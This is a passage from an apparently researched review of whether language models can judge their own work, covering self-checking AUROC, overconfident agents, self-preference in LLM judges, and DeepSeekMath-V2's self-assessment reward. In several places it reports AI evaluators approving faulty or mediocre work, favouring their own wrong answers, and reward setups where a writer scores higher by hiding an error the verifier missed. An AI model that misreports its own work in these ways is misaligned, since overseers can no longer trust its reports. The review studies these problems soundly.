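Another measure of self-checking is whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gives its two right answers 90% and 60%, and its two wrong answers 70% and 30%. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so a badly overconfident model can still score 1.

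Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether each answer was correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, AUROC rose from 0.765 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 0.886 for the seven-billion-parameter one. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it rose from 0.548 to 0.667. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored below 0.5, the level of chance, on both sets, so size alone did not make a model good at judging its own answers.

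The high ARC-Challenge score may overstate how well the larger Qwen model checks its own answers. Phalod selected those answers by comparing the average likelihood of the words in each option, and only 60% of them were right. The model may have caught some errors that it wouldn't have made if asked the question directly. On TruthfulQA, checking also did worse than a signal that takes less computation. That signal, the total probability the model gave to its preferred option, scored 0.742.

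*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) examines how models in the Qwen2.5 family, up to 72 billion parameters, change their answers after seeing what other models chose. Blocking only the harmful changes requires knowing which original answers were right, so Hu measured how well each model's confidence and output probabilities indicated this.

| Parameters (billions) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 0.5 |
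| 7 | 0.78 |
| 14 | 0.73–0.77 |
| 32 | 0.76–0.83 |
| 72 | 0.81 |

The 72-billion-parameter model's figure is for ARC-Challenge; it scored 0.67 on TruthfulQA. Hu's measurements are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise in self-knowledge after seven billion parameters, though Hu concludes that it levels off there. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 in this comparison and 0.89 in another of Hu's tests on ARC-Challenge, a larger difference than any between the four bigger models. The smallest model, listed here at chance, scored 0.72 elsewhere in the paper.

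The largest model also got about 95% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, which leaves roughly ten wrong answers per 200-question run. Those ten probably include answers to the most deceptive questions in the set, while a smaller model's errors include many that are easier to notice. If so, a steady AUROC means checking improved about as fast as the remaining errors became harder to detect.

The smaller models scored lower on harder problems. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.85 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 0.58 on the more difficult MATH problems. The AUROC of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.69 to 0.62.

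### Better checkers and subtler errors

Researchers can separate the two questions by changing the writer and the checker one at a time, as Song and colleagues did with the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew when a more capable model checked the same writer's work, and it shrank when the same checker judged a more capable writer, because that writer's errors were harder to detect. When a model judges its own work, greater capability changes both the writer and the checker, so the two effects partly cancel out.

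Newer models show the first effect on mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracy ranging from 76.6% for the open Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. These figures correspond to values of 0.53 and 0.75 for the factor 1 − f − n. The smaller open models accepted more flawed proofs. One poorly suited prompt lowered GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3%.

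*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) provides evidence of the second effect. It measures how well a model's explanation lets an evaluator tell whether its answer is right. It compares three models with seven or eight billion parameters and four much larger ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. The more accurate models' explanations were not easier to verify. When these models were wrong, the error was often harder to detect from their explanations than from those of the small models. A judge reading a large model's work therefore sees fewer errors, but each may be more convincing.

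### How long a trained judge stays useful

Developers often train a judge once and then use it on answers from newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the judge's accuracy. They trained three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to tell the right answer from the wrong one in a pair written by a single model. The answers came from an older, weaker group of models, which solved 17–26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42–50%.

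The researchers trained each of the three models with three methods, which made nine judges. When trained on the older models' answers, all nine did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on newer answers improved every judge on those answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The retrained judges could still handle older answers, with results ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than before.

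Eight of the nine retrained judges did better on the newer answers than on the older ones. Much of the original drop must therefore have come from unfamiliarity with the newer answers, which further training can fix, rather than from stronger models' answers being harder to judge. Judges that received extra training on newer answers, without starting again, also lost much less accuracy when they moved from old answers to new ones.

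This makes ageing less of a problem for a judge that keeps learning from the policy's latest answers, as Kimi K2's critic did, as long as someone keeps supplying labels. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, every label came from an answer key. Most of the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, in one case by 10.2 points, even when the answers came from the same models as before.

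### Frontier models judging their own work

Most of the measurements above come from small open models, many of which answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. Frontier models, the most capable ones available, usually reason before answering and often work for many steps with tools.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. Each attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes an average of 107 lines of code across four files. A new session of the same model, unable to run the code, then read the task, the proposed change and the surrounding code, and estimated the chance that the change was correct.

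| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC | AUROC when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and they ranked good changes above bad ones about as often as guessing would. The figures are rough because there were only 100 tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, the uncertainty range runs from 0.46 to 0.70. All three models ranked the tasks slightly better when they made their estimates before any code existed, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is.

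Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a faulty one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instructions lowered the estimates for good and bad changes by about the same amount. That makes the estimates more realistic but doesn't help train a policy, since GRPO cancels uniform shifts.

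These results look very different from those of Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, whose models scored working bug fixes above broken ones 99% of the time in a fresh session (an AUROC of 0.99). The models and tasks differed, so the cause is uncertain, but task difficulty is a likely one. On tasks that a model fails most of the time, it may lack the understanding needed to write a correct solution or to recognise one.

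Overconfidence also appears outside programming. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) studied eight models as embodied agents, which carry out tasks by acting on their surroundings. All eight judged their results more accurately after finishing than they predicted them beforehand, but they still generally overestimated how much they had completed. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy late in the task, when they had to confirm new steps and check that earlier ones still held.

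*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared three frontier models with six smaller ones and found that the frontier models' descriptions of their own behaviour were not detectably more accurate. The frontier models' predictions also fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted their own. The study covered tendencies such as flattery rather than the correctness of answers, but it suggests that larger models get better at predicting AI systems in general without gaining special insight into themselves.

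Some of the small-model results therefore apply to current models. Overconfidence and weak self-checking on hard problems appear in both groups, and larger models are better checkers when the material stays the same. The exact level at which Hu's AUROC flattened does not apply, because the models and questions in that study were so different from current models and their work. Newer models have also replaced the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and may do much better on the same tasks. Researchers could test whether checking keeps pace with capability by giving each new generation tasks that it solves about half the time and measuring how well it ranks its own attempts. A rising AUROC would then mean that checking was improving faster than errors were becoming harder to find.

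## Whether models are lenient toward their own work

The overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in frontier models is a practical problem when a model builds software unattended, because a model that approves half-finished work stops too early. In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, which makes Claude, described several months of work on this problem. When Rajasekaran asked Claude agents to evaluate their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This tendency was strongest in visual design, which has no equivalent of a unit test.

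### A separate evaluator

Rajasekaran used one Claude agent to build and another to evaluate. When the task was a web page, the evaluator opened it in a browser, clicked through it, and scored it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Its instructions included example designs with detailed scores, which brought its judgments closer to Rajasekaran's taste. The builder then revised the page, and they repeated this for 5 to 15 rounds. Scores generally rose before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one.

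Using a second agent did not by itself remove the leniency. In early runs of a similar system for whole applications, the evaluator found real faults, then decided they were minor and approved the work. It also missed subtler bugs because its tests were superficial. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading became reasonable. Even so, making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making a builder critical of its own work. Because the corrections came from a person, this is closer to the middle view, in which outside results keep correcting the judge, than to unaided self-evaluation.

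In the clearest comparison, two systems received the same one-sentence request for a program that lets users design and play retro video games. One was an Opus 4.5 agent working alone. In the other, a planning agent expanded the request into a specification with 16 features. The builder and evaluator then agreed on tests for each stage, including 27 criteria for one stage, before the builder wrote any code. According to Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200.

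The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The full system's games were playable but had some flaws, such as a character that overlapped the platform it had landed on. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* lists two of the bugs the evaluator caught. A tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. Users also couldn't reorder animation frames, because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. The evaluator looked for such bugs by operating the program, so its verdicts rested partly on an outside test.

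Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while this work was under way. The new model could build for longer without losing track, so Rajasekaran dropped the separate stages and moved the evaluation to the end. The evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 did reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a run that built a music production program in about four hours for $124, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't capture any sound. It was less useful for judging the music itself because Claude can't hear.

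This is one engineer's account, and the comparison of the two game programs was not a controlled trial. The full system cost 22 times as much as the single agent and worked from a much more detailed plan, so the evaluator may account for only part of the improvement. The experience with Opus 4.6 supports the prediction that better models will need less checking on a given task. But someone still has to find out which tasks the new model does reliably, and a favourable assessment by the model itself isn't enough to show that.

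### Leniency and self-preference

A judge may overrate its own work because it overrates everything. Self-preference is the narrower tendency to favour its own answer over an equally good one from another model. Rajasekaran's evaluator tended to rate model-written work generously in general, so it may have been lenient without having a self-preference.

Leniency and self-preference affect training differently. GRPO cancels leniency that raises every score in a group equally. Leniency does matter if the judge has to pass or fail each answer, because it creates false passes. It also matters if most scores end up near the top of the scale, where good and bad answers get similar scores. Self-preference is most obviously a problem when the judge compares the policy with another model, for instance to decide whether training has worked. It could also distort GRPO if the judge favours those of the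 policy's answers that are most typical of its own style.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that favours its own answer may be right. If a judge picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons, and that answer is better in 70% of them, there may be no bias. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at questions that the judge got wrong and a rival got right, so that picking its own answer is always a mistake. But a judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer. If it picks at random, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time and appear heavily biased.

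### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated guessing from bias by changing who had written the wrong answer. The judge first compared its own wrong answer with a rival's right one. It then compared the same right answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question. For example, if a judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for the third model's 36% of the time, only the four-point difference counts as self-preference. The other 36 points, 90% of the original figure, come from the judge's difficulty with the questions.

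The researchers applied this control to reruns of four earlier studies, covering 16 models and tasks such as mathematics, coding, translation and summarising. It removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. This average covers 50 of the 54 combinations of model and task, leaving out four that involved GPT models. The paper's abstract seems to describe 89.6% as the share of self-preference found in the results that remained statistically significant, but the introduction describes it as a reduction, and the detailed results support that.

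This average can make the remaining bias look smaller than it often was. Some judges voted for the third model's wrong answers more often than for their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets cases where substantial bias remained. In 28 of the 54 combinations, the judge still favoured its own wrong answers by a statistically significant margin of 1 to 23 percentage points.

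Larger models tended to keep more of the bias. The pattern is clearest for the Qwen2.5 family on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects:

| Parameters (billions) | Wrong answers tested | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
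| 32 | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The smallest model judged wrong answers much as if it were guessing, whoever had written them. The largest voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, but for another model's only about 43%. Because the largest model made far fewer mistakes, it cast the equivalent of about 31 votes for its own wrong answers, compared with about 93 for the smallest. But self-preference accounted for about 10 of the largest model's votes, compared with about 5 of the smallest's.

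A large model may favour its own wrong answer because the false belief that produced the answer also affects its judgement, as sceptics of self-evaluation would expect. To test a version of this explanation, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only third-model answers with the same mistake as the judge's. The results were less precise but consistent with the main ones, so a shared wrong conclusion probably doesn't explain all of the bias. The judge may also favour its own wording or reasoning.

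The control is less reliable for open-ended tasks such as translation, because other language models determined which answers were worse. Most of the judge models are also several generations old.

### Whether more capable judges are fairer

Among newer models, self-preference does not rise steadily with capability. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other.

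Each judge saw its own answer beside an equally good one, in both orders. A vote for its own answer counted only if the judge made the same choice both times. The researchers then subtracted a baseline, how often the judge consistently chose a given answer when it had written neither. They also tested whether each judge could pick the better of two answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

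| Judge | Picks the clearly better answer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | +22.6 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 85% | +3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | +2.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Judges about equally good at spotting the better answer differed by more than 50 points in self-preference. DeepSeek-V3.2 was no more accurate than the earlier V3-0324 but much more biased, so replacing a judge with its successor can increase bias.

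Claude Sonnet 4.5's result is compatible with Rajasekaran's experience, because a judge can prefer other models' answers in a direct comparison and still score its own work too highly when it sees that work alone.

The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin that defined equal quality, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. On deliberately difficult cases, people agreed with the equal-or-unequal classification 79.8% of the time. The baseline also can't remove the effect of a judge's general preference for a style that its own answers happen to have. For example, a judge that writes detailed answers and scores all detailed answers higher will appear to prefer its own work.

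Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four of the most biased judges by having them choose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of these choices decided the result. Having the judge explain its reasoning before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Roytburg and colleagues also had mixed results with step-by-step reasoning, which increased the bias in Qwen models.

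### Rubrics and hidden names

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested two precautions against leniency: giving the judge explicit criteria and hiding who wrote each answer. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question against five criteria and ranked them, without seeing the models' names.

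Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average. This measure compares different judges' opinions of the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes well. The average bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

Neither giving the judges criteria nor hiding the models' names reduced the bias much. When the researchers removed the criteria for 100 of the questions, the bias was 1.26 positions, almost the same as with them. On another sample of 200 questions, showing the models' names reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The judges favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden, so they were probably responding to something in the answers themselves.

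GPT-5.6 Sol was the most biased judge. It placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, where 1 is best, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did, which was close to the largest possible difference because they already placed its answers second on average. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, so a developer who looked only at its scores would have concluded that it was harsh on its own work.

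Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show how often a judge was right when it disagreed with the others. Ansari and colleagues also had no control like the swapped wrong answers, so they can't tell whether a judge favored its own work or just had unusual standards for medical advice. A judge with unusual standards will write answers that meet them and rank those answers highly. The distinction matters less to a developer who wants a model to judge itself, because a bad answer can get through either way.

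*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. Some of those selections were better than the others, and nearly every judge rated Kimi K2.6's highly. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge harshness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same rating, they found no overall self-preference.

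Adding labels then reintroduced a bias. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another language model's averaged about 4.5. The difference was nearly the same whether or not the label was true.

The medical study may have found no such effect because it used model names, and a judge may not connect the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself. The effect may also depend on the task. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a bug fix did not by itself raise the model's rating of the fix, and a bug fix gives the judge more definite evidence of quality than a list of story elements does. Hiding authorship is still a sensible precaution, but it does not change how the judge responds to familiar writing.

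### Judges' preference for AI-written text

A judge drawn to familiar writing might also prefer any model's writing to a human's. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Aligning Autoresearch* (first posted September 2026). They removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from each of a set of published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the experts' originals, seeing each pair in both orders. The models chose the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

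The preference grew stronger when the judges used a standard rubric, with criteria that GPT-5.6 had generated for each section. The AI-written version then scored higher every time. The criteria tended to list specific claims, methods and results that a section should mention. Even a judge that applied them correctly could therefore choose the worse section, because they rewarded repeating material from the whole paper and penalised experts who had left it out on purpose.

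The researchers then had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for generating rubrics so that the experts' sections would score higher than the AI-written ones. With the revised rubrics, the experts' sections also scored higher on papers the researchers had not used for the revisions. The judges could therefore distinguish the two kinds of writing when they had suitable criteria. But this can't confirm that the experts wrote better, because the researchers assumed they did when setting the goal.

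That assumption is reasonable for carefully chosen papers, but the study has little direct evidence for it. Its only human ratings are 38 blind comparisons made by the researchers, 18 of them on sections of their own papers. They preferred the model trained with the revised rubrics to its untrained version in 16 of the 18 comparisons on paper sections and 19 of the 20 on stories. None of the comparisons was between AI-written text and an expert's original.

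The LessWrong forum post *on slop 1* compares human-written text with a model's rewrites. Its author, the only human reader, ranked them without knowing which was which and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the model judge preferred it in 5%.

For some kinds of writing, people share AI judges' preference for AI text. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI-written reviews of research papers with unusually good reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge and former journal editors both preferred the AI-written reviews in a large majority of blind comparisons, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). A judge that favours AI text may therefore be right, and a developer needs knowledgeable readers to tell whether it is. The evidence on peer review is mixed,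 though. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

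## Whether models can be trained to judge their own work accurately

Rajasekaran made an evaluator less lenient by rewriting its instructions. Developers can also train a model to judge, as Whitehouse and colleagues did by rewarding correct verdicts. In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to check mathematical proofs, write them, and report accurately on the faults in its own proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025).

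Proofs need a judge because many have no final answer to compare with a key, and because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches a correct answer. Proof-checking software avoids both problems, but it only works on proofs written in a formal language, and DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

### A verifier, and a check on the verifier

The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The team then trained a language model, the verifier, to read a proof without a reference solution, list its faults and score it. If the reply had the required layout,

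verifier's reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematician's score|

Under this formula, if the mathematician gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gives it 0 earns the full reward, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. The mathematicians therefore also scored some of the verifier's reviews on whether the faults they described were real and justified the score. The team used these scores to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a review rated 0 earns nothing even if its score is accurate.

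The average rating of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while its scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, and the verifier had been rewarded for raising them, so the increase is weak evidence of better reviews.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a judge's reasons need checking. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. The researchers also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check proofs. On 94 proofs not used in its training, it caught 67% of the invalid ones when its reward depended only on the verdict and 72% when the reward also depended on its reasons, a difference of at most five proofs. It caught 85%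 with more expert annotations, extra examples of valid proofs, and a rule that eight separate checks must all accept a proof.

A verifier can also match experts' scores without following the mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that a crude rule correctly judged 65% of the proofs in one expert-labelled collection, while GPT-4.1 correctly judged 61%. The rule rejected every proof whose problem mentioned a triangle, and accepted the others only if they contained a row of hyphens.

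Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on that collection. On a separate set of proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with known answers, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose only from 60% to 63%. The researchers suspect the model mostly learned to notice signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications.

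### Rewarding an honest assessment

Before DeepSeek trained the proof writer to assess itself, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The team therefore had it write a proof followed by an assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

assessment score = (1 − |claimed score − proof score|) × quality of the assessment

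The proof score comes from the verifier, and the quality term is a meta-verification rating of the written assessment. A reply in the wrong format receives no reward.

Suppose a proof has a fatal error, so its score is 0. If the writer admits this and describes the error accurately, it earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it claims that the same proof is correct, the term in brackets becomes 1 − |1 − 0| = 0, and the whole reward is 0. The table gives the reward for every combination, assuming a quality of 1 throughout:

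| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The writer can't do well by producing bad proofs and admitting that they're bad, because an honest assessment has a weight of only 0.24, while a correct proof earns 0.76 even if the writer wrongly judges it to be flawed. Honesty matters most on problems the writer can't solve. If all eight proofs in a group have fatal errors and only one comes with an honest assessment, that one gets a GRPO advantage of +2.65. The small weight doesn't reduce this advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a plain pass/fail reward, the writer would learn nothing from this group because all eight proofs would get the same reward.

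The formula doesn't teach the writer to report its confidence. Suppose the writer thinks a proof has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. Claiming a score of 1 earns an expected assessment score of 0.6, claiming 0.5 earns 0.5, and claiming 0 earns 0.4, so the writer does best by claiming 1.

The method measures honesty partly by whether the writer agrees with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a score of 1, a writer that noticed the error receives a reward of at most 0.76 for reporting it and up to 1.00 for not reporting it. The method therefore depends on the verifier still finding the writer's mistakes as the writer improves.

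### How repeated checks replaced human labels

DeepSeek labeled new proofs by having the verifier review each one many times. When a review reported a fault, the report counted only if most of several meta-verification checks confirmed it. The lowest score from any review became the proof's label if enough confirmed reviews gave that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, the label was 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians.

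The method relies on a fault being easier to confirm than to find. If a single review has a 20% chance of finding an error, 16 independent reviews have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. Training on the resulting label can then teach the verifier to find errors in one review that used to take many. But if every review misses an error, the proof gets a label of 1, and the verifier learns to accept that error.

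In each round, the team trained the verifier first and then started training the writer from the verifier's parameters. Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figures.

Most of the outside information came in earlier. Mathematicians had scored both proofs and reviews, people had written the contest problems and scoring guidelines, and the starting model had been fine-tuned on reasoning in mathematics and code. The last two rounds come close to self-evaluation, but they depended on standards that the verifier had learned from people. Kimi K2's critic, by contrast, was corrected using checkable results throughout its reinforcement learning.

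### Who graded the results

For the contests, one model wrote and checked all the proofs. It started by writing 64 proofs for each problem and reviewing each proof 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Human experts | Solved 5 of 6 problems |
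| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Human experts | Solved 4 of 6, with partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate contest | Human experts | 118 of 120 points; the top human score was 90 |
| IMO-ProofBench | Human experts | Beat Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half and was competitive on the advanced half |
| 91 in-house problems | DeepSeek's own verifier | Beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
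| IMO Shortlist 2024 | DeepSeek's own verifier | Proofs improved with repeated self-checking and revision |

The experts' grades are strong evidence that the whole system writes good proofs. The last two results are weaker evidence because the writer was trained to raise that verifier's scores. One of them, the IMO Shortlist result, is the main test of whether the model can pick out its own best proofs. The contests offer some evidence that it can, since every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 reviews. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model typically identified real faults in its own work.

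Shao and colleagues don't compare their writer with one trained without the self-assessment reward, but a later system suggests that this reward isn't essential. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied DeepSeek's reward for one version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but cut the weight on self-assessment from 0.24 to 0 and raised the weight on the proof score from 0.76 to 1. That version and two others, working together, received 30 of 42 points from official graders at the 2026 IMO, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. The system still did a great deal of checking, and one of the other two versions had trained on more than 236,000 examples of proof verification written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

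The official grades also revealed an error that the model judges shared. Nemotron's verifiers and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both estimated Nemotron's score at about 32 points. Both panels gave too much credit on problems 3 and 6, the two that were hardest for them to grade. The official graders awarded only one point on each. Using judges from three other developers did not reveal the error.

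### Learning to solve by learning to check

Training a model to check its own answers may also make it better at solving problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen2.5 models answer mathematics problems and marked the answers against a key. Each model then received a problem and one of its own answers, and earned a reward only for correctly judging whether the answer was right. The researchers balanced the training data so that half of the answers were right, and left out problems that the model always got wrong.

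They compared this with ordinary training, which rewards correct answers, and with alternating between the two. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the average answer length (in tokens) in brackets.

| Parameters (billions) | Trained to solve | Trained only to check | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.2% (1,604) | 21.7% (1,227) | 22.7% |
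| 3 | 28.5% (3,273) | 29.5% (1,936) | 29.4% |
| 7 | 38.9% (4,458) | 38.4% (1,152) | 40.3% |

On average, the models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and gave shorter answers. But some results differed widely. On the 2025 AIME, for example, the largest model scored 11.7% after training to check and 18.1% after training to solve.

One likely explanation is that judging an answer without an answer key often requires working out the problem, so training a model to check answers would partly train it to solve problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models also learned to notice their errors as they worked, which would explain the shorter answers. In a separate test, the largest model recovered more often from mistakes the researchers had inserted into its reasoning.

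Ordinary training to solve problems improved checking less reliably than training to check did. When judging solutions written by a different model, the smallest model was right 46% of the time both before and after training to solve, but 62% after training to check. The largest was right 64% of the time before training, 69% after training to solve and 70% after training to check. At that size, training to check was barely better than training to solve, and Chen and colleagues tested no larger models.

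*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) similarly finds that as models improved at a task through pass/fail rewards, they generally got better at judging whether their results were right, but could get worse at judging the reasoning behind them. Training on tasks with several rounds of tool use did more to improve their judgments of reasoning.

These results support the premise that judging is a trainable skill. They don't show that a model can learn it without outside tests, because every label in Chen and colleagues' experiments came from an answer key.

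### More checking at the time of use

A developer can also improve a judge's verdicts without further training by having it judge the same work several times. Moshkov and colleagues tested this on 300 difficult proofs, using 16 judgments per proof from two versions of Nemotron. The jury of three other models determined which proofs counted as correct.

| Judgments needed to accept a proof | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
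|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| All 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The strictest rule suits a search for one good proof, because wrongly passing a bad proof ends the search, while wrongly failing a good one only delays it. In training, the same rule would leave four in five correct proofs unrewarded.

Requiring unanimous judgments doesn't catch an error that every judgment shares. One accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. The two versions of the model had passed it 16 times out of 16, and a third version passed it eight times out of eight. Mahdavi and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-5, which accepted 7 of 48 proofs by a weaker model although all 48 had critical errors. Taking the majority of five verdicts did not help. When they used judges to select the best proof from several, the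 benefit of more judgments levelled off at about 32 per proof.

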